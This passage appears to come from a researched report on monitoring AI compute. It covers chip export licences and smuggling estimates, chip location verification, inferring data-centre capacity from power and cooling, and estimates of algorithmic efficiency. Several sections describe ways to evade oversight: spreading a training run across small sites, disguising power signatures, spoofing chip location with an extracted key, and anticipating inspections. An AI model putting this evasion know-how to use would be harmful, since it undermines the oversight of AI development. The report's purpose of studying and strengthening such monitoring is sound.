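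Licences give the government a list of named buyers and the quantity each one wants, which no public dataset contains. The law normally keeps this information confidential, but in November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing tables for China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia. Subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent could each buy another 75,000 from AMD, which doubled both groups' allowances. An outsider who searched only for the parent companies' names would probably have missed the subsidiaries' allowances.

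Even the government's list records approvals rather than chips in use. Its tables mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped", and Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping H200s to China despite holding some licences. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several big Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so counting the approvals as deliveries would have added nearly 900,000 H100e to a Chinese stock of about two million.

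### Estimating how many chips smugglers moved

Some chips reach China without a licence. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates how many using two methods, both of which start with indictments and investigative journalism.

One way to estimate how many chips have been diverted to China is to track them as they leave legitimate sellers. Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that: employees of the server maker Supermicro (141,000) and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000). Epoch AI's central guess is that outsiders detect a quarter of all diversion. Its model's median estimate is 530,000 H100e, lower than the 1.1 million that comes from dividing 282,000 by a quarter, because the model first discounts the allegations to account for those that remain unproven and for chips that may never have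 reached China.

The other method starts from the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal. The model multiplies the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000), then scales the result up to account for buyers who arrange their own imports.

| Estimate, through the end of 2025 | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
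| Diversion from legitimate sellers | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale inside China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI's combined estimate | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |

The combined interval is narrower than either of the others because Epoch AI averaged the two estimates. That is fair if their errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both. The agreement with Zakaria is not strong confirmation either, because his figure builds on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI's resale model borrows from the same work. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which Epoch AI places between 10% and 80%. Epoch AI drew on tax evasion and corporate fraud to choose the central value, and nobody has measured the rate directly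 for chips.

Trade statistics offer a partial check that does not depend on smugglers being caught. When goods move between countries, both should record them. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. At $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e, the missing $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about a fifth to a third of the 660,000. A gap like this can have innocent causes, since importers usually record where goods were made and exporters record where they are going next. Still, the amount is plausible for one of several smuggling routes.

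Trade data can also give an early sign of diversion. Tom's Hardware reported at the time that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million a year later and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Malaysia was also building data centres, so the surge gave investigators a place to look but did not prove diversion. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth a total of $13.4 million, less than 1% of the gap in the Malaysian statistics.

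### Checking where a chip is

BIS already draws on licences, trade data, intelligence, tips and visits to buyers, and American authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would also require a way to verify the location of exported chips.

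Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five methods of tracking chips and concluded that only two are good enough, as one of the researchers explains to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The two are physical inspection and ping-based verification, in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Hong Kong would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because network congestion also causes delay.

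The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than pings. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the policy institute IAPS, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system relies on a secret key that each chip uses to prove its identity, and Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracts the key can make the chip appear to be anywhere.

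The chip industry's trade association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions that they could track chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

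Negotiators were considering the bill for inclusion in the annual defence act, with a final text due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March allows up to a year before chips need any mechanism, lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, and describes inspections only as "periodic". An owner who knows when an inspection will happen can return chips before it, so a rule that relies on inspections must make them random or short-notice.

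### Hardware price-performance

Better chips are the easiest efficiency gain in AI to observe. Chip designers publish peak speeds and usually announce a new generation a year or more before they deliver it. Prices become public through analysts, contracts and court cases.

The smuggling cases contain usable prices. In two that involved only H100s, the price works out at $25,000 a chip. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 each, and Epoch AI assumes that four-fifths of the missing chips were the newer B200. At 2.2 H100e per chip, that comes to about $15,300 per H100e, so a dollar bought 1.6 times as much computing as in the H100 cases. The two generations are about two years apart, so the improvement is roughly 1.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* implies a similar rate. The performance of leading installations doubled every nine months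 while their hardware cost doubled every year, so performance per dollar also rose about 1.3x a year.

Both results are below the 1.49x a year that Epoch AI measured across all chips sold since 2023. Part of the difference probably comes from Google's and Amazon's cheaper in-house chips, which raise the average as they make up more of the total. Shipments also shift quickly to a new generation of chip once it is available. Google's manufacturing partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their total computing power doubled because the average chip was about 20% more powerful.

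Even slow, visible progress in chip speed reduces the number of chips a rule has to catch. At 25% utilisation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 52,000 H100s. With chips 2.3 times as fast, it needs about 23,000. If chip speed keeps growing 1.41x a year, the number halves every two years, so a rule that covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips would soon miss such a run. Writing the limit in H100e or operations solves that problem, but the run still gets cheaper. At the prices above, its hardware would cost $1.3 billion with H100s and $0.8 billion with the newer mix, so more buyers can afford it.

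Peak operations also don't reflect all of the improvement. After accounting for memory and the connections between chips, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6x. By the first measure, a count in H100e understated the year's growth by a factor of about 1.8.

### What a chip count misses

Chips made and used inside China don't appear in export records, and their makers disclose less than Nvidia does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the total in two ways, by adding up every source of chips and by working backwards from the computing that Chinese models need. Domestic production matters more for forecasts than for the current total. In Rhodium Group's scenario of strict American enforcement, if China's chip production grows slowly, the United States has 17 times as much compute in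 2030 as Chinese firms can use. If it grows quickly, the United States has five times as much.

Rented chips cause a different error. Country shares count a chip where it ends up, even if a Chinese developer is using it remotely. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes such rentals because they were generally legal at the time. Rhodium Group estimates that enforcing the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences would widen the American lead in 2027 from 6x to 12x. If that is right, then without those measures, remote access, smuggling and H200 sales would together supply about half of Chinese firms' compute that year.

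Old chips barely affect the total but could matter a great deal to an overseer. Chips probably last three to six years, and Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired ones from its total. When the stock grows 2.5x to 3.3x a year, chips more than three years old make up only 3% to 6% of it. At the end of 2025 that was 0.6 million to 1.3 million H100e, enough for 10 to 25 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of those chips left the factory before anyone was checking where they were, and a bill that covers new exports would apply to them only if they changed hands across a border or within a foreign country.

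Sales and customs records also don't show whether an installed chip trains models, runs experiments or serves customers. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a register of the work each chip has done, which inspectors could check by re-running a sample of that work. They acknowledge that this would need computers that both sides trust, and that most such methods need years of further development.

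## Estimating computing capacity from electricity use and buildings

Sales records show how many chips exist, but rarely where they run. Electricity use helps locate them. A large installation needs heavy power lines or its own generators, and because running chips turn nearly all the power they draw into heat, it also needs cooling equipment, which usually stands outside the building. Outsiders can measure both the power supply and the cooling equipment, then estimate how many chips the site holds and how many operations they can perform. This method works well for the largest sites but much less well for a single training run, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only a few per cent of the power of a one-gigawatt site.

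### From megawatts to operations

The conversion divides the power by two quantities and multiplies by two more:

operations per second = site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per chip × peak speed × share of peak achieved

PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, called IT power. The difference goes mostly to cooling. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its data-centre database, uses a default PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners. Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by its server and network. For a recent Nvidia server, IT power is about 1.74 times the power of the AI chips alone, so at those PUEs between 41% and 48% of the electricity entering a site reaches the chips.

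A site with 1 GW of IT power could run about 700,000 H100s at 1.4 kW each. That is roughly the power per chip at SpaceX's first large data centre in Memphis, which ran 100,000 H100-equivalents on 139 MW in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. If a run achieves a fifth of that speed, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the whole site performs 10²⁶ in about four days. The same run on 30,000 chips would take about 96 days and draw 42 MW.

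Newer chips draw more power but do much more computing with it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes SpaceX's second Memphis site, which had about 440,000 Nvidia B200 and B300 chips on 946 MW of IT power by June 2026. The table repeats the calculation for those chips, still assuming they run at a fifth of peak speed.

| | H100 | B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.15 kW |
| Speed relative to an H100 | 1 | 2.5 |
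| Chips on 1 GW of IT power | 714,000 | 465,000 |
| Time for 10²⁶ FLOP on all of them | 4.1 days | 2.5 days |
| IT power for 10²⁶ FLOP in 96 days | 42 MW | 26 MW |
| IT power for 10²⁵ FLOP in 96 days | 4.2 MW | 2.6 MW |

An analyst has to keep updating the figure for power per chip. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing per watt at the largest sites has therefore grown about 1.4x a year, so an estimate based on last year's chips will be about 30% too low.

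The share of peak speed is harder to estimate because only the developer can measure it. Denain and Wu's cost estimates use 15% to 35% of the H100's peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25%, the middle of that range, a chip does 2.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so the gigawatt site needs 6.5 days instead of four, and 30,000 chips need 156 days instead of 96.

Companies also differ in which equipment they count when they report megawatts. SpaceX's share-listing document gives the first cluster at Colossus 2 "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean the servers alone. Adding the network and other computing equipment brings IT power to 239 MW, and a PUE of 1.4 brings site power to about 335 MW. Mistaking site power for IT power in the gigawatt example would overstate the number of chips by 20% to 40%.

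Chip names can be similarly ambiguous, and power use can help show what they mean. The same document lists 110,000 "GB200 processors". Strictly speaking, a GB200 contains two B200 chips, which would make 220,000 chips. But 210 MW shared among that many would be less than 1 kW each, too little to run a B200 and its share of a server, so the figure must refer to single chips. Nvidia's data sheets can also mislead, because they usually quote speeds that apply only when a chip can skip half of the arithmetic. Anyone who copies those speeds without halving them will overestimate computing capacity by a factor of two.

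### Where the power figures come from

Developers ask for electricity long before they use it. In May 2026, ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, was tracking about 438 GW of large loads seeking a connection, about 89% of it for data centres. That grid's record demand is 85.5 GW (ABC13, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*), so developers will leave much of that queue unbuilt.

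ERCOT discounts such figures heavily. Its planning document *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025) counts 55.4% of the load that utility officers have vouched for by letter, then 49.8% of that amount for data centres, because those that opened between 2022 and 2024 drew about half of what they had requested. A 100 MW data centre therefore counts as 27.6 MW. Even at that discount, the data centres in the 2026 queue would draw 108 GW, more than the grid has ever supplied, so requests without an officer's letter deserve a larger discount. Utility Dive reported that ERCOT told the state's regulator it had concerns about using a preliminary forecast that included the utilities' figures for large loads.

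Permits describe a site in more detail. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need air-quality permits, which list the number and size of the generators. The generators' combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though a growing number of the largest AI sites have much less backup capacity. Applications may also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Local governments differ in what they publish, and outside the United States there may be nothing online.

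Epoch AI looks for three features in satellite images that together distinguish AI data centres from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Free, low-resolution images are enough to show when the land was cleared and the roofs were built. Counting the fans requires images in which each pixel is 30 centimetres across or less.

Epoch AI then estimates how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Drones with thermal cameras can show whether the equipment is running, which satellites often miss.

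According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to read the images, and the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies. An overseer would probably have to train its own image analysts.

Some sites generate their own electricity, so grid records miss some or all of their use. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that on-site gas may power 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. Turbines are visible but easy to miscount. Cleanview reports that when campaigners sued over the turbines that supply Colossus 2, they believed there were 33. The state regulator then confirmed 46, and Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May 2026.

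### What energy totals can check

The IEA estimates that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. Its latest projection for 2030 is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Dividing by the hours in a year gives an average of 55 GW in 2025 and, using the latest projection, 114 GW in 2030.

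These totals set a ceiling on chip counts, so a count that implied 60 GW would have to be wrong. If 12 million to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, at 0.85 to 1.4 kW each and a PUE of 1.3, they drew between 13 and 29 GW. That is a quarter to a half of the power that all data centres used, which is plausible for AI's share.

A single run is too small to find in the totals. The 30,000-chip example uses about 126 gigawatt-hours including cooling, or 0.03% of the 2025 total. Electricity use is also a poor measure of what the chips achieve, since the IEA finds that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year.

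### A run of 10²⁶ operations in an ordinary data centre

The 42 MW example is far above the size at which satellites start to miss data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put that limit at about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They draw on work by Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in a small sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this one analysis.

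The limit comes from cooling. Above 5 to 10 MW, operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which look out of place beside a 2,000-square-metre building. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. A 100 kW installation, with about 100 chips, fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

So an overseer would probably see the building that houses the 10²⁶ run, but would have little reason to single it out. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which they said was probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads of this size. The run could also take place inside a site already under observation, where it would occupy about 4% of a gigawatt of H100s and leave the rest free for customers. Epoch AI lists three users for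 Colossus 2 (Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceX's own AI division), and an observer outside the site could not see which of them is training a model.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs 4.2 MW over 96 days, or 2.6 MW with newer chips, so it fits in a building that satellites can't reliably tell apart from others. Monitoring only runs of at least 10²⁶ operations would miss most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which used less than that.

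A power meter at the site can provide some of the missing information. During training, thousands of chips compute and exchange results in step, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built software that tracks this rhythm. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%, when the operator made no attempt to hide them, and attempts to disguise the rhythm mostly failed over a full day of observation. In small-scale tests, the most effective disguise made training considerably more expensive. The method requires the overseer to know about the site and have a meter there.

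### How accurate outside estimates have been

Where Epoch AI found better evidence to check its cooling-based estimates against, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted the model using some of the same reference data. Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so an estimate of 500 MW implies an 80% range of roughly 360 to 700 MW.

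Colossus 2 is a better test because the satellite estimates came before SpaceX published its figures. In September 2025, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. SpaceX's filing later implied 239 MW of IT power for the cluster that started up in October. For June 2026, the cooling equipment suggested about 850 MW and the generating equipment about 900 MW, compared with 946 MW derived from the filing. Epoch AI's estimate of 340 MW for Colossus 1 is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the site it rents has over 300 MW.

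Outside evidence can also correct an owner's claims. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling at a site whose owner claimed a gigawatt. Even 350 MW was too high an estimate for the chips in use. Epoch AI recorded 239 MW of IT power that month, unchanged since October, although builders had nearly finished a new array of fans. When a site opens in phases, cooling is installed before the chips, so counts of cooling equipment measure what the site will soon be able to run.

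Forecasts have been less accurate than measurements. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of site power in February 2026. Assuming a PUE of 1.3 or 1.4, the later record implies site power of 640 to 690 MW in early April and more than 1.2 GW in mid-June, so the forecast was two to four months early.

The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's model for cooling towers gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The fans turned out to belong to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat. Capacity is easy to underestimate at a standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious fans outside even when it houses tens of thousands of AI chips.

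An analyst who knows how much power a site has will still misjudge its computing capacity if they assume the wrong chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. With the chips at Colossus 2, the same power would support 200,000 H100-equivalents. The Huawei site has 18% of Colossus 2's power but 7% of its computing capacity.

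Most sources overstate current electricity use. The IEA notes that data centres often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers over time, and that sites with on-site gas need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than demand. An analyst can detect this by comparing sources that are wrong for different reasons. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW. If a site has 500 MW of grid connection, 480 MW of generators and only 200 MW of cooling, it is probably unfinished. If the cooling is also in place but thermal images show that most of it is cold, the site is idle or waiting for chips.

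These checks cover only known sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database includes 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and says that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant amount. The 42 MW run would fit in one of those sites.

### Training spread over several sites

A developer does not have to put all 30,000 chips in one place. In ordinary training, the chips share their updates after every step, which requires very fast connections. Low-communication methods let each group of chips work alone for many steps before exchanging results with the others, so ordinary long-distance links can be enough. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how this can make oversight harder, because each site's computing and network traffic can look like that of a business that does not use AI.

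The table divides the example run into equal parts and leaves out the computing that splitting wastes, so the developer would need more chips or more time than the table shows.

| Chips per site | Sites needed | IT power per site | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 42 MW | Clearly a data centre, one of hundreds |
| 5,000 | 6 | 7 MW | Below the size satellites reliably find |
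| 2,048 | 15 | 2.9 MW | Cooling like a large hospital's |
| 100 | 300 | 140 kW | A container with air conditioning |
| 16 | 1,875 | 22 kW | A small commercial customer |

Splitting a 10²⁶ run across six sites is enough to keep each site under the 10 MW limit. Scher and Thiergart expect that without restrictions, developers would keep large runs in a few big data centres because that is easier. Under a ban, a violator would have good reason to spread a run across more sites, so they think inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small ones.

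Splitting a run across more sites also creates more places where someone might notice it. Suppose an overseer has a 10% chance of finding any one site, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is 47% with six sites and 79% with fifteen. But smaller sites are harder to find. With 300 sites, the chance of finding at least one is 95% if each has a 1% chance of being found, and 26% if each has a 0.1% chance. Finding one site might not expose the whole run unless records or staff there lead to the others.

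Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied how far electricity records could narrow the search. Even 16 H100-equivalents steadily draw about 20 times as much power as a typical household, so Parshall could rule out homes and consider only commercial and industrial meters. An installation that shares a meter with a larger business does not show up directly, so Parshall used the distribution of meters and their load patterns to estimate how many premises inspectors would have to visit. In many scenarios, the number was similar to the roughly 30,000 inspections that OSHA, the American workplace-safety regulator, carries out each year.

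That depends on access to utilities' records, which a foreign government could refuse, and an operator with its own generator would not appear in them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) likewise recommend combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspect sites, but expect data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden to be hard to detect this way.

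Besides tracking chips, Scher and Thiergart propose hindering distributed training by giving each group of, for example, 128 chips fast internal connections but only a very slow connection to everything outside. The slow connection could carry the text that goes in and out when the group answers users' questions, but not the much larger updates that training requires. Installing this limit requires physical access to the chips, so it would not restrain chips the overseer has not found.

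## Estimating algorithmic efficiency from published models

Algorithmic efficiency can't be observed in accounts, customs records or power infrastructure, so analysts infer it from published models. They need to know each model's release date, training compute and capability. They calculate the rate of improvement from how much less compute a newer model needed to match an older one.

Central estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves run from about 3x to 60x a year. If training a model of a given ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, it would take 10²⁵ in about two years at 3x a year, or in less than seven months at 60x. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the same range and warns that any compute threshold would have to keep falling to match.

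### Finding the cheapest model at a fixed capability

The more direct method starts with a capability level, such as a score of 40 on some index. The analyst lists every model that reaches it, then keeps the first one and each later one that used less training compute than every earlier model on the list. They then plot the logarithm of training compute against release date for these models and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the rate at which the required compute falls.

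In a hypothetical example, the first model to reach a given capability level took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in January 2024, another took 2 × 10²⁴ a year later, and a third took 2.5 × 10²³ in January 2026. The compute needed fell 40-fold in two years, or about 6.3-fold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. It took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). It estimated a separate slope at each of twelve score levels. The slopes ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, with a median of 16x. An average weighted toward the levels MIRI trusted most was about 60x.

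As a check, MIRI compared two models from Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months after the older one, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. A tenfold reduction in seven and a half months is equivalent to about 40x a year.

Epoch AI tried the same approach in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a December 2025 paper written with researchers at Google DeepMind. The rates for its ten capability bands ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of 10x, and Epoch put the exercise in an appendix because it considered the method unreliable. In one example from the paper, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or 244 million, in a year. OpenAI was more efficient than xAI that summer, but the time between the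 two releases does not measure how long the improvement took.

### Fitting a line to capability and compute

The other method uses all the models at once and assumes a formula that links them. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is the easiest to follow:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability and F is its training compute in FLOP. The coefficient k is the capability a developer gains by scaling up with the same methods, and b is the capability the developer's algorithms and data add at any scale.

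To get C, Epoch AI combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Separating k from b is harder, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. Epoch AI compared models that one developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods. Within such a family b stays the same, so any difference in capability comes from compute. The average k across three families of Meta's Llama models was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units, roughly two-thirds of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

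Once k is known, b for any other model is C − k × ln(F). Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To hold capability constant while b rises by that much, ln(F) has to fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77. F therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 5.9, which rounds to the 6x a year.

Small changes in k greatly change the estimate because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family's k of 0.20 implies that algorithmic efficiency improves 4x a year, while Llama 3.1's k of 0.12 implies 20x. Estimating k from every model with a known compute figure, instead of from families, gives 2.7x or 3.5x, depending on which models count as the frontier. Estimating k and the yearly rise in b together in one regression gives 20x, but compute and release dates rise together so closely that the regression can hardly separate their effects.

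The best-known estimate, 3x a year, comes from an earlier model of the same kind, which Anson Ho and colleagues published in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and measured capability by how well a language model predicts the text in two fixed collections. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with an interval of 2 to 22 months. This is equivalent to 2.8x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 64x.

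### Working backwards from prices

Training compute is often secret, but prices are public. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls. Their regression has the form

ln(price of running the benchmark) = a + β₁ × performance + β₂ × years

where β₂ is the yearly change in price for models that score equally well. A β₂ of −2, for example, would mean that prices fall by a factor of e², or 7.4, every year. With prices from April 2024 to November 2025, they found declines of 5x to 10x a year on tests of science, mathematics and programming.

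That figure includes the effects of cheaper chips and shrinking profit margins. To remove the margins, the analysis covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition keeps their price near cost. Dividing by the improvement in hardware, about 1.3x a year, leaves roughly 3x for algorithms. This result measures the cost of inference, which a developer can cut without making training cheaper, for instance by spending more on training a smaller model.

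*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates of efficiency progress into an average of 2.5x a year, giving half the weight to the price-based estimate. The paper uses simulations to test whether AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which they keep speeding up AI research with no more chips or people. The explosion never happened when efficiency progress was in the slowest fifth of its range, and happened 85% of the time when it was in the fastest fifth. No other input affected the result nearly as much.

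| Estimate | Data from | What stays fixed | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 2012–2023 | Accuracy at predicting text | 3x | 1.5x–64x |
| Epoch AI, fitted line | To 2025 | Capability scale | 6x | 1x–50x |
| Epoch AI, cheapest model | To 2025 | Capability scale | 10x | 2x–400x |
| MIRI, cheapest model | 2023–2025 | Index of ten benchmarks | 16x–60x | 2x–30,000x |
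| Gundlach and colleagues, price of use | 2024–2025 | Benchmark score | 3x | 1.5x–6.8x |
| Tadepalli, weighted average | 2012–2025 | Mixed | 2.5x | 1.5x–7.5x |

Some of the ranges in the table are confidence intervals, and others are the spread between different subsets of the data.

The 10x a year (2x to 50x) in Epoch AI's newsletter is Ho's own judgement of this evidence, and it includes RL. MIRI's overall forecast was 20x (2x to 200x). Both judgements were made after looking at the numbers above, so they should not count as additional evidence. Ho also worked on three of the six estimates in the table, which share much of their data and many of their assumptions.

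### Leaders and followers

Much of the spread arises because the estimates measure different things. MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach a capability with less compute once somebody has reached it. The fitted line is meant to measure progress at the frontier, which is how much further the leaders get from a given amount of compute because their methods have improved.

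Catch-up should be faster because followers know that the result is possible, and often roughly how to achieve it. They can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. Whoever trains the small model saves compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train the large one.

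Epoch AI therefore left distilled models out of its main estimate, while MIRI kept them in because it expects developers to learn from whatever models already exist. An overseer who wants to know when a dangerous capability will reach smaller companies needs the catch-up rate with distillation included, but that rate is far too high for predicting what the leaders will build next. Epoch AI's exclusion is rough, because companies seldom disclose whether they distilled a model. When Epoch AI put the known distilled models back, its estimate fell only from 6x to 5x.

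RL explains another part of the gap. The 3x estimate covers only pretraining and ends in 2023, before the first reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the training compute to reach a given score on some science and mathematics tests. Spread over two years, a tenfold gain is about 3.2x a year, which multiplied by 3x is close to Ho's best guess of 10x. This match is rough, since the tenfold gain may have been a one-off.

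Higher running costs may also offset part of the saving in training. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best models rose between 3x and 18x a year. On the science benchmark, about half of the measured progress came with higher running costs. A model that reaches an old score with a tenth of the training compute may need many times as much compute per answer, so its total saving depends on how much people use it.

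### Wasteful starting points and over-prepared models

Fixed-capability estimates are sensitive to the first model that reaches each level. If its developer used far more compute than necessary, the next model will seem like a breakthrough. Grok 3 was the first model in MIRI's data to score above 45. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also scored above 45 with around a tenth of the estimated compute. The 30,000x slope comes from this level.

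Critics argued that the whole result depended on Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both known for heavy use of compute. When MIRI recalculated without them, the weighted average fell from about 60x to 44x, while the median stayed at 16x. The median is the better summary of such scattered slopes, so the objection does little to weaken the estimate. One sceptic of the method still used the same data to forecast that the compute needed to match a leading open-weight model would fall about 13-fold over the following year.

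Developers may also train models to do well on the benchmarks themselves. Newer models would then look more efficient than they are in ordinary use, and both methods would overstate progress. Epoch AI tested this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks they ignore. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the published ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

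A gap of 0.12 units could still matter. If it all arose in a single year, the true rise in b would be 0.177 instead of 0.297, and the 6x estimate would fall to 2.9x. If it were spread over three years, the estimate would fall only to 4.6x. The test also cannot detect training that improves performance on exam-style questions in general, because that would raise scores on both groups of benchmarks.

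### When laboratories differ in skill

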